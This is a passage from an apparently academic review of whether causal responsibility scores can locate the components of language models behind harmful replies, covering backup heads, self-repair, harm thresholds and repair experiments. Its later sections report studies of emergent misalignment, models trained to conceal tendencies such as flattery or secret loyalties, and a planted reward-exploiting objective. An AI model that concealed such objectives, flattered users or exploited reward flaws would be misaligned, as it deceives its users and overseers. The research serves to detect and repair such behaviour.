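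Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because, in their view, these patches reveal facts about how networks represent information. They apply the test to the third neuron of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as a genuine carrier of the signal. Part of that neuron's direction also lies where it can't affect the output. With that part removed, a patch from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject this direction too.

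This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and expect this to strengthen their point, but a direct calculation with the rescaled direction gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 3,072 neurons feed 768 output dimensions.

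A better argument is that linear algebra has no preferred axes. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. They add that in their GPT-2 examples, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. That is a reason to count components as separate parts, but it doesn't favour neurons over other directions inside a component.

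The two sides also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Patching the MLP block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that a component can matter without deciding the answer alone, and that three components with such an effect would reliably change it. Chockler and Halpern would presumably agree, because their measure gives partial scores to parts that matter only in combination.

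More recent evidence supports the concern about learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search could change a network's output even at internal sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways, described earlier, also support this concern. But these results don't settle whether two directions that normally cancel each other out are part of the network's mechanism.

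Méloux and colleagues think the two sides can largely resolve the dispute by stating their goals. Someone who wants to control the model can use any patch that works reliably. A responsibility score is supposed to explain a reply the model has already given, and for that purpose Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case, because a direction that affects the output only after an edit is unlikely to have caused the unedited reply.

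### Ways to choose the parts

The easiest response is to state the parts along with the score. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow and the explanations that their evidence can't distinguish. For a responsibility score, that means listing the variables, the replacement values and the allowable settings. This fits Halpern's view, but a developer could abuse it by choosing a very fine division that makes every component look unimportant.

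Requiring the score to be stable across several sets of parts would make this harder. The investigator could repeat the analysis with neurons, autoencoders of different sizes and learned subspaces. Scores below 1 will probably change often from one set to another, given Leask and colleagues' findings on splitting. But the score can be unique without a unique set of parts. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, evidence can identify a quantity without identifying a single explanation, provided that every explanation consistent with the evidence gives the same value.

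Allowing only linear maps removes the worst of the freedom that Sutter and colleagues describe. They recommend this only when researchers have reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly, and they cite evidence that some features are not stored this way. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these maps may partly learn the task themselves. The restriction also still allows every rotation, including the one that made a dormant direction look like a cause.

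Another option is to decompose the network's parameters instead of its activations, writing the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. An investigator could treat each piece as a variable that is either present or removed. Because the pieces add up to the original weights, this approach could avoid the unexplained remainder that autoencoders leave. But requiring the pieces to add up to the weights doesn't determine a unique set of pieces. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, is the sum of a piece that copies the horizontal direction and a piece that copies the vertical one, but it is also the sum of two pieces that each copy one diagonal direction. The investigator would have to choose between such divisions using the requirement that few pieces be active, which may not always favour one division.

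### What would settle the question for one model

The question may have an answer for a particular model and behaviour, such as compliance with requests to break into email accounts, even if it has no general answer. Researchers could build several competing sets of parts, use each to predict which combinations of edits would turn a harmful reply into a refusal, and test the predictions by making those edits on new prompts. Some of these prompts would vary one suspected concept while keeping the others fixed because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, no method can separate two concepts that always change together in the data.

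The experiment would need two controls. The first is to run each method on a copy of the model with random weights, where it should fail. If it succeeds, the answer probably comes from the method rather than the model. The second is to compare every subspace edit with copying the whole state at the same place, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

If one set of parts predicted the results clearly better than the others, investigators would have a strong reason to count those parts. If several sets predicted the results equally well and gave the same piece of the network the same score, that score would still be valid. But if they gave it different scores, its degree of responsibility for the behaviour would depend on how investigators divided the model.

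## Whether the scores recover redundant and backup components

After investigators agree on a set of components, they must decide whether responsibility scores are worth computing. Ablating components one at a time takes much less computation, and Mueller's main argument against it is that redundant components hide one another's effects. The scores are worth the extra computation only if networks contain such redundancy and the scores reveal it.

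### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case is the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to predict that John gives a drink to "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified three primary heads, called name movers, and eight backups. Gong and colleagues have since measured how much the backups compensate when the primary heads are ablated, using the margin by which the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". The margin averages 2.57 in the intact model and falls only to 2.29 when all three primary heads are ablated, because the backups' direct contribution roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the primary heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

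To confirm that the backups carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by another 0.57, a clear effect, but about 1.7 remained, so the model would still answer "Mary" on a typical prompt. A responsibility score requires a contingency that reverses the outcome, and this one usually wouldn't. To score one of the primary heads, an investigator would have to find other components to change as well.

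McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024 and, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a few MLP neurons whose output normally opposes a head's signal and weakens when that signal disappears.

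If ablating a head shrinks the residual stream, LayerNorm enlarges whatever the remaining components wrote. When this rescaling causes the repair, there is no backup component to score. An investigator could prevent the rescaling by treating the scaling factor as a variable and freezing it. When Gong and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains little of why they become more important in that model.

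Further training can change how much a model repairs itself. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measured self-repair after ablating one name-mover head as the head's direct contribution to the margin minus the drop in the margin. Self-repair increased with fine-tuning on the same task.

### Scoring a primary head and its backup

The simplest version of this situation has two heads. Let P be 1 if the primary head writes the harmful token, and B be 1 if the backup does. The backup turns on only when the primary head is off, and either head is enough to make the reply harmful:

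$$B = \lnot P, \qquad Y = P \lor B.$$

In the actual run, the primary head is on (P = 1), the backup is off (B = 0) and the reply is harmful. Ablating the primary head turns on the backup, so the reply stays harmful and the but-for test fails. If the investigator freezes the backup at 0 and then ablates the primary head, the reply becomes harmless. The primary head is therefore a cause under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, but its score depends on how the investigator treats the frozen backup.

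| Rule | Primary head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a variable is free | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen variables count in the denominator | 1/2 | 0 |
| The state with both heads off is not allowable | 0 | 0 |

The backup scores 0 in every row because turning it on could never make the reply harmless. In this sense, the scores don't recover backups. The backup appears only in the list of variables the investigator had to freeze, so anyone who plans to disable the primary head needs that list as well as the score.

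When the modeller rules out accurate throws that miss, Suzy still scores 1/2, because the investigator can suppose that Billy never threw. The primary head scores 0 because the two-head model has no variable that plays the role of Billy's throw. If the backup also needed a signal T from elsewhere in the network, so that B = T ∧ ¬P, the investigator could switch off T instead of overriding the backup, and the primary head would score 1/2 again.

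Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, give a reason to accept the score of 0. In their example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on the same light. Intuitively, the switch isn't a cause of the light being on. Halpern's modified definition counts it as one, because the investigator can freeze the unused circuit as "off". Lee and Bareinboim's own definition allows the investigator to hold a variable fixed only if changing the candidate cause wouldn't affect that variable. This rules out freezing the unused circuit, and it would also rule out freezing the backup head.

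They argue that a model can distinguish preemption from switching only if it represents how the outcome came about. Their definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause in the detailed rock-throwing model. A head that directly writes the harmful token resembles Suzy's throw, while a head that only determines which of two later heads will write it resembles the switch. An investigator who recorded only whether each head was on or off couldn't tell these cases apart.

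### Backups that are already active

Real backups may not behave like switches. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons' signal in one step, the researchers moved it gradually from its actual value towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A backup that switched on would show no response at first and then a jump. Most of the later units they examined instead followed a straight line,

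$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where E is the unit's contribution to the answer. The dose λ is 1 when the core neurons have their actual values, −1 when they have the opposite statement's values, and 0 halfway between. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights.

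In the same test on GPT-2 small's name-copying task, which changed two of the primary heads, seven of the ten known heads in later layers followed the same kind of line, all as counterweights. Five of the seven were documented backups. The strongest was a head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict, with a slope seven times the next largest.

This is good evidence against an on-off switch within the normal range of activations, though only for two simple tasks. The lines flatten beyond that range, and an ordinary ablation, replacing one primary head's output with its average, went beyond it on 40% of prompt pairs. The doses used to check the lines also lay between the doses used to fit them, so another smooth curve might fit equally well.

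A partly active backup can have a positive score. Suppose the primary head adds 2 points to a harm score, while the backup adds 0.5 when the primary head is on and 2 when it's off. If the reply is harmful at 1 point or more, freezing the backup at 0.5 makes the primary head decisive, and the backup still scores 0. If the threshold is 0.4, the backup's usual 0.5 points are enough to make the reply harmful, so the investigator must remove both heads to make it harmless, and each scores 1/2. A counterweight that opposes the harmful token on the actual run scores 0, because removing it would only strengthen the token.

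Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much repair comes from each source. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and compared the contribution lost, D, with the fall in the final margin, H:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

R is the reduction in suppression by suppressing heads, B is the net increase from all other components, and N is the effect of rescaling. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Other components supplied 0.51 (B), weaker suppression 0.32 (R), and rescaling the rest (N). An investigator who looked only for backup heads would miss about half of the recovery.

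The amount of repair fell sharply with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after damage that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored slightly more than it had lost, whereas the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. This is partly because the suppressing heads had less influence in the larger model to begin with, about 5% of the normal margin compared with 25%. Compressing the heads instead of ablating them produced the same pattern.

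If self-repair also weakens with size on other tasks, ordinary ablation will miss less in large models, and the argument for contingencies will be weaker. But 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the study covers only one kind of task. It also measures how components respond to damage, so it would not detect two heads that were already fully active and each sufficient alone.

### What OR gates connect

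In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by sorting a circuit's connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Heimersheim and Nanda had already shown that noising and denoising give different results for AND and OR circuits, and Chen and colleagues worked out how this affects automated searches. The last column of the table gives each input's responsibility in a two-input gate when both inputs are active and the gate alone determines the outcome.

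| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Responsibility of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | One input or none | 1 |
| OR | One input or none | All inputs | 1/2 |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs | Depends on the threshold |

The number of OR inputs that noising finds depends on the search method. A greedy search removes whichever input it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the second. A method that estimates each input's effect from gradients misses both. Most circuit searches use noising, so their results can leave out the components for which responsibility scores are supposed to be useful.

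Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search. They assigned a connection to an OR gate if only denoising found it, an AND gate if only noising found it, and an ADDER gate if both did. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, fed the same later head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word.

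The measured proportion of OR gates depended on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. ADDER gates contributed most to the output with all three methods. The classification also assumes that the noising and denoising searches return circuits of about the same size, since otherwise some ADDER connections are misclassified.

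The replacement value can affect the classification too. In cases like those Khemais constructed, where patching one component changes the decision but ablating one doesn't, the same components would look like an AND gate under patching and an OR gate under ablation. Even so, an investigator could use these gates to decide which contingencies to test. If an OR gate joins four heads, the natural way to test one is to disable the other three.

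### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions gives the most direct evidence about scores below 1 in real language models. In the table, a set of neurons from the 12 selected counts as successful if patching it reverses the model's preference, for example from "Scar" to "Simba".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful set for *The Lion King* | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
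| Responsibility of each member | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| Questions with two successful sets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Variance that an additive model explains | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Neuron pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

The responsibility scores assume that the rest of AC2(b) holds, and they apply only to these 12 neurons and this patch. Patching in activations from a different two-step question also substantially reduced the models' preference for the right answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the computation rather than from supplying "Simba".

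The evidence of redundancy is that many answers survived every single-neuron patch. Two successful sets with no neuron in common are not evidence of redundancy, because changing either set was enough to reverse the original answer, which therefore depended on both. Such non-overlapping sets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, appearing in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

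Because the effects are nearly additive, testing contingencies reveals little here that ordinary patching would miss. If the effects were exactly additive, the smallest successful set would consist of the neurons with the largest individual effects. An investigator could find it by measuring each of the 12 neurons separately and then adding them to the set from largest effect to smallest, which takes at most 24 runs instead of 4,096.

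But this doesn't show that hidden backups are rare, because the selection method favoured neurons with visible effects of their own. The experiment was also small, with at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz patched only the last token of each prompt. Rounding errors of up to half a logit could have hidden weak interactions.

Components can overlap more in other models. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied a transformer trained on gene activity instead of text. Ablating two related features together had about 74% of the effect expected from ablating each separately, and ablating three together had about 59%. The study tested only eight groups of three, and a language model may behave differently.

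### The cost of a search

Even Yavuz's 4,096 subsets don't cover every test the definition allows, because the investigator may also freeze some neurons at their original values while changing others. Each neuron can be changed, frozen or left to respond, so 12 neurons give 3¹² (531,441) combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 5 × 10⁶⁸.

Exact methods can avoid testing most combinations separately, but they have worked only on small problems. The method in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* handled up to 28 variables within three minutes but always ran out of time at 34. It solved some cases with 56 variables when the search was limited to causes with at most eight members. A brute-force search finished every test only when there were 20 variables or fewer.

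Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm scales well when each variable has few direct causes and causal chains are short. But a transformer component has many direct causes, because it reads a stream that every earlier layer has added to. Lee and Bareinboim tested the algorithm on models with up to 20 variables.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable even for simple feedforward networks, and that some are hard to approximate. These, too, are worst-case results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification tools to find circuits with provable guarantees, such as agreement with the full model across a continuous range of inputs or patched values. A similar guarantee for a responsibility score would be valuable because it could cover a range of replacement values. However, the paper's experiments used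 vision models, and a circuit that reproduces a behaviour isn't the same as a smallest set of changes that stops it.

A more realistic estimate would use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose each head has one replacement value, the outcome is a single decisive token, and a group of processors completes 1,000 runs per second.

| Search | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 1,024 | 1 second |
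| Greedy removal of ten heads | 10,195 | 10 seconds |
| Every set of up to three heads | 179 million | 2 days |
| Every set of up to three, with one other head frozen | 183 billion | 5.8 years |
| Every set of up to four heads | 45.7 billion | 1.4 years |

An investigator could therefore find every set of three or fewer heads whose removal stops the output, as long as the search doesn't freeze any others. The search would take longer if each test meant generating a whole reply and asking a judge about it. Freezing one other head makes the search about a thousand times larger, which is a serious limitation because the definition handles preemption by freezing.

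A greedy search removes whichever head lowers the harm score most, then repeats with the remaining heads. If it finds five heads whose removal makes the reply harmless, and all five are necessary, each has a responsibility of at least 1/5, subject to the remaining AC2(b) checks. The search can't establish that no smaller set would also make the reply harmless. It can also fail completely if two redundant heads have no visible effect until both are removed.

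Gong and colleagues' method helps with that problem when the investigator already knows the primary heads. It measures every other head's effect before and after the primary heads are removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effects grow. This takes 284 evaluations in GPT-2 small and would take about 2,000 in Llama 3.1 8B. The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Its rankings were much less accurate on a broader set of repair mechanisms, with an average correlation of 0.12 with measured repair, so they are better for choosing which heads to freeze or remove first than for ruling heads out.

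Searching neurons or learned features is even harder. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position, which form about 105 billion pairs. Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours to ablate 4,065 features one at a time in the gene-activity model, using 20 cells for each. At the same speed, testing every pair of those features would take about four years.

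## Whether a score for a harmful output shows what to fix

A developer who pays to find the components responsible for a harmful reply presumably wants to stop the model from giving similar ones. Before searching, the investigator has to define the harm as a yes-or-no outcome, even though a language model produces probabilities over a long series of tokens and a judge often grades the finished reply on a scale.

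### Where to draw the line

In the four-unit example, A, B, C and D add 3, 2, 2 and 1 points to a harm score of 8, and the reply has so far counted as harmful at 5 points or more. Other thresholds give different responsibilities:

| Harmful at or above | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 points | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 points | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

At a threshold of 7, removing any one of A, B or C makes the reply harmless, but removing D leaves exactly 7 points, so the reply stays harmful. No contingency makes D decisive, because no combination of A, B and C supplies exactly 6 points. At a threshold of 2, the reply stays harmful until A, B and C have all been removed. As the threshold falls one point at a time from 8 to 1, D's responsibility is 1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/4. A component that seems irrelevant at one threshold can therefore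 matter at the next.

The threshold also matters with real judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 replies that two Llama models gave under an automated attack. One judge graded the replies from 1 to 5, and its rate of harmful replies is 4.6% if grades of 3 and above count as harmful, but 1.3% if only the top grade does. Another judge's rate hardly depends on the threshold, because most of its grades are close to 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale. People labelled 48 of the replies as harmful, and the evaluators disagreed with one another about 39 of those.

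A scoring scale can also be coarser than it looks. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, counts an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The judge gave only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the verdicts depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relies mainly on a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between a misaligned answer and an aligned one.

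The investigator should also check that the reply was harmful. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a single verdict of "harmful" is weak evidence of harm for some attacks, particularly those that sample many replies. If the verdict is wrong, the search will find whichever components produced the wording that misled the judge.

### Random seeds and averages

Sampling requires another choice. The investigator can replay the recorded noise, so that every counterfactual leads to one definite reply, and score the reply that the user actually received. The alternative is to score the probability of harm. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, do this for the people and companies behind a system of AI agents. They define the contribution of a party p to a harm event ω as

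$$\kappa = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}],$$

where τ is the sequence of actions that the agents took and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence without p's decisions. An investigator could apply the formula to an attention head.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply on 90% of random seeds, but on only 60% when one head is ablated. The head's contribution is then 0.3. If every seed that is harmful without the head is also harmful with it, the head was decisive in a third of the harmful replies, by the same arithmetic as for Joe's insecticide. If the other harmful replies each needed one further change before the head became decisive, its responsibility is 1 in a third of the harmful replies and 1/2 in the rest, for an average of 2/3. Including the harmless seeds, where its responsibility is 0, lowers the average to 0.6. These numbers measure different things, and none of them is the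 head's score for the logged reply, which is either 1 or 1/2.

Responsibility can be averaged over seeds and prompts, similar to how degree of blame is calculated. This average describes a type of behaviour and depends on the mix of prompts. A head with responsibility 1 for replies about email break-ins and 0 for all other replies would average 0.02 if prompts about email break-ins made up 2% of the mix and 0.5 if they made up half.

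### A mediation study of harmful completions

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce harmful text. They used six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and the same request about a book. They ran the harmful prompt, patched in a component's activation from the harmless prompt, and calculated

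$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}}\rVert_1 - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M) - P_{\text{safe}}\rVert_1 .$$

The first two P's are the next-token probabilities on the two prompts, and P\* gives the probabilities on the harmful prompt after the patch to component M. The distance between two sets of probabilities ranges from 0 to 2. A positive effect means the patch moved the model's next-token probabilities closer to those on the harmless prompt.

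Middle layers had effects close to zero, late layers had positive effects, and the final layer had a negative one. Most of the late effect came from MLP blocks. It was about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most attention blocks had effects near zero. Small groups of neighbouring neurons had effects of around 0.0001.

Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that a sparse set of neurons acts as a gate for harmful content. But intervening on small groups of neurons had no statistically significant effect, which we would also expect if many neurons contributed to the harmful content. The formula also doesn't measure whether the model complied with the request, so a positive effect could reflect only the change of topic from bombs to books.

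The main results are averages over prompt pairs, so they concern a type of prompt. Ganguli and Moraffah also traced the bomb-and-book pair through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Patching layer 22 had an effect of 0.26 and changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". This is evidence about a single run, but neither word is obviously part of a refusal or a set of instructions, so it's hard to connect the change to harm.

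### Features linked to broad misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment measures harmful answers more directly. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal change that causes this behavior in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, then ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much each one's activation had increased.

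The researchers then steered the models with the top 1,000 features, adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations. For ten of these features, adding the direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The strongest of the ten responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and its change in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

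These rates over 44 prompts support the claim that the features can raise or lower the frequency of malicious answers, but they don't establish that the "toxic persona" feature caused a particular answer. The researchers also chose each feature's steering strength by how far they could push the model before more than 10% of its answers became incoherent, whereas a responsibility score would need a replacement value that represents the feature's absence.

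Large shifts in features' activity are, on their own, a poor guide to what to fix. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the features that shifted furthest after similar fine-tuning had no evident connection with alignment and instead tracked things like prompt structure.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used causally tested features to prevent misalignment. They selected 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever training pushed one of those features in the harmful direction. On prompts they hadn't used to select the features, a strong penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers became incoherent. Across six subjects, a weaker penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random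 features, or features chosen only because they had shifted most, at best reduced misalignment partially.

The misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for longer, apparently because it began to use other directions at or before the same layer. This resembles the problem of backup heads, except that the backup may not exist yet when an investigator computes the scores.

In Nadaf's experiments, fine-tuning on bad advice made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct give misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing a small subspace associated with reckless speakers throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the reckless-speaker subspace after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, and three later edits to the weights failed. A responsibility score describes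 a finished model on one run, so the 36% reduction is more relevant than the drop to 0%, although both are averages over many answers.

### Audits of planted behaviour

Audits test whether an investigator can discover a model's hidden tendency. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 such tendencies, including flattery and a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator identified the tendency in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

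Tools that inspect a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. In one set of runs, the investigator noticed opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoder features, up from 1 without them, but two prompting tools succeeded 15 times. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams found a planted objective of exploiting flaws in a reward system.

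An investigator succeeds in AuditBench by naming a model's tendency, so the results describe what the model generally does but don't trace that behavior to particular components. A responsibility score couldn't replace such an audit, because the investigator needs a harmful output before looking for its causes.

### Whether the located parts are the ones to change

Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around locating the components behind a behaviour, steering them and so improving the model. The four units show how this process can go wrong when it relies on responsibility scores. At a threshold of 5, all four units score 1/2, but removing two of them doesn't always prevent the harmful reply. Removing B and D, or C and D, leaves 5 points, which is still enough to produce it. Removing A and D works but leaves 4 points, so another prompt that added a point from elsewhere could produce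 a harmful reply again. Chockler and Halpern's formula is based on the smallest change that makes a part decisive, so it doesn't measure the margin of safety that a good repair needs.

Early evidence about factual knowledge suggested that finding where a model stores a fact does not show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. They used a form of denoising to measure how much information about each fact each layer carried. They then replaced each fact with a false one by editing different layers with ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the localisation results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at almost every layer they tried.

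Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a located layer doesn't establish that the layer was necessary or the best place to edit. They measured information in layers, not responsibility, but their point also applies to responsibility, because a component can be a good place to override a behaviour without having caused it.

Later work suggests that testing a weak intervention is a better guide to what to fix. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) steered small language models on 3,000 test items, looking for settings that changed the intended answer without damaging related knowledge or general abilities. The best type of learned direction had such a setting in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. How clearly a layer represented the answer did little to predict which cases would work, but the response to weak steering predicted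 the effects of stronger steering much better. This counts in favour of responsibility scores, which are also based on interventions.

Different methods can also identify different components. In *reward-lens*'s tests on ArmoRM, a model that grades replies, the components with the largest direct contributions to a grade were mostly not the ones that mattered most under patching. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.03.

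Even locating a fault precisely may not lead to the best repair. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that asked needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one matched the request. In all five models, adjusting one direction at a single layer produced the correct action in 72% to 100% of new cases, while random directions changed at most one case in 74. But retraining only the layers around that point consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning in just one model. Ordinary fine-tuning won in three, and results for the fifth were mixed. The researchers had written down two rules in advance to predict which method would win, and both failed.

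Zavattari and colleagues had first chosen a different fault, in which agents repeated questions the user had already answered. The fault disappeared when the surrounding software showed the agent its previous question. An investigator who considered only neurons and attention heads would have missed this fix.

Knowing which components to change sometimes helps. *REAL* (2025) reports effective steering in eight language models, using modules chosen by how well their activations distinguish one behaviour from another. Ganguli and Moraffah steered the three layers with the largest effects and improved the models' defence against harmful prompts by about 4%, but they compared this only with the unsteered models. But Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% without targeting any feature, by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code.

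### How to test the scores

An experiment could find out whether responsibility scores improve repairs:

1. One team plants harmful behaviours in several models, using parts that it selects. Some models have one route to the harmful output, and others have two redundant routes.
2. A second team, which doesn't know the routes, computes scores on one set of prompts and writes down which edits should stop the harm. Changing a part that scores 1 should be enough by itself. A part that scores 1/2 should need a named partner.
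3. The second team makes these edits on new prompts. For comparison, it makes equally large edits to low-scoring parts, edits the parts with the largest individual effects, and tries ordinary fine-tuning.
4. Both teams measure side effects, then train the repaired models further to see whether the harm returns.

The low-scoring parts should match the high-scoring ones in layer and type. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) illustrates the value of such controls with Qwen3-1.7B. In that study, 5% of the model's components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on its decision, 2.85 times as much as matched random components did. In a similar analysis of the model's explanation of its decision, the ratio was initially 2.42 but fell to 1.85 on separate data, below the minimum of 2 set in advance.

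The edits should also use the same replacement values as the scores. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in a model based on the wiring of a fly's visual system by replacing connections one at a time. One gradient method's estimates had an average correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when the replacement values matched, but only 0.13 when the estimates assumed zero and the test used an average.

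The results could depend on how the first team plants the behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and colleagues, 2026) found that the general abilities of a model with a planted behaviour, and the naturalness of its outputs, help to predict how well interpretability methods recover the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that worked on models trained with documents describing a behaviour often failed on models trained with demonstrations of it. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in ordinary training. The first team should therefore use several training methods, but a good result still might not carry over to harm that nobody planted.

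Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment already includes held-out prompts, two judges, comparisons with other features and measures of side effects. To test responsibility scores, it would need to use them in place of steering effects and check them against a known cause. Nadaf's results show why side effects need careful measurement. The removal that prevented misalignment also reduced the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, from 0.902 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1. However, both results came from the same judge's alignment grades, so raising those grades would automatically have lowered the measure of the narrow behaviour.

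The scores would be worth the extra computation if high-scoring parts made better repair targets than the parts with the largest individual effects, especially in the models with two routes. If ordinary fine-tuning repaired the models just as well with no more side effects, developers wouldn't need the scores to prevent further harmful replies, though the scores might still explain why a harmful reply occurred.
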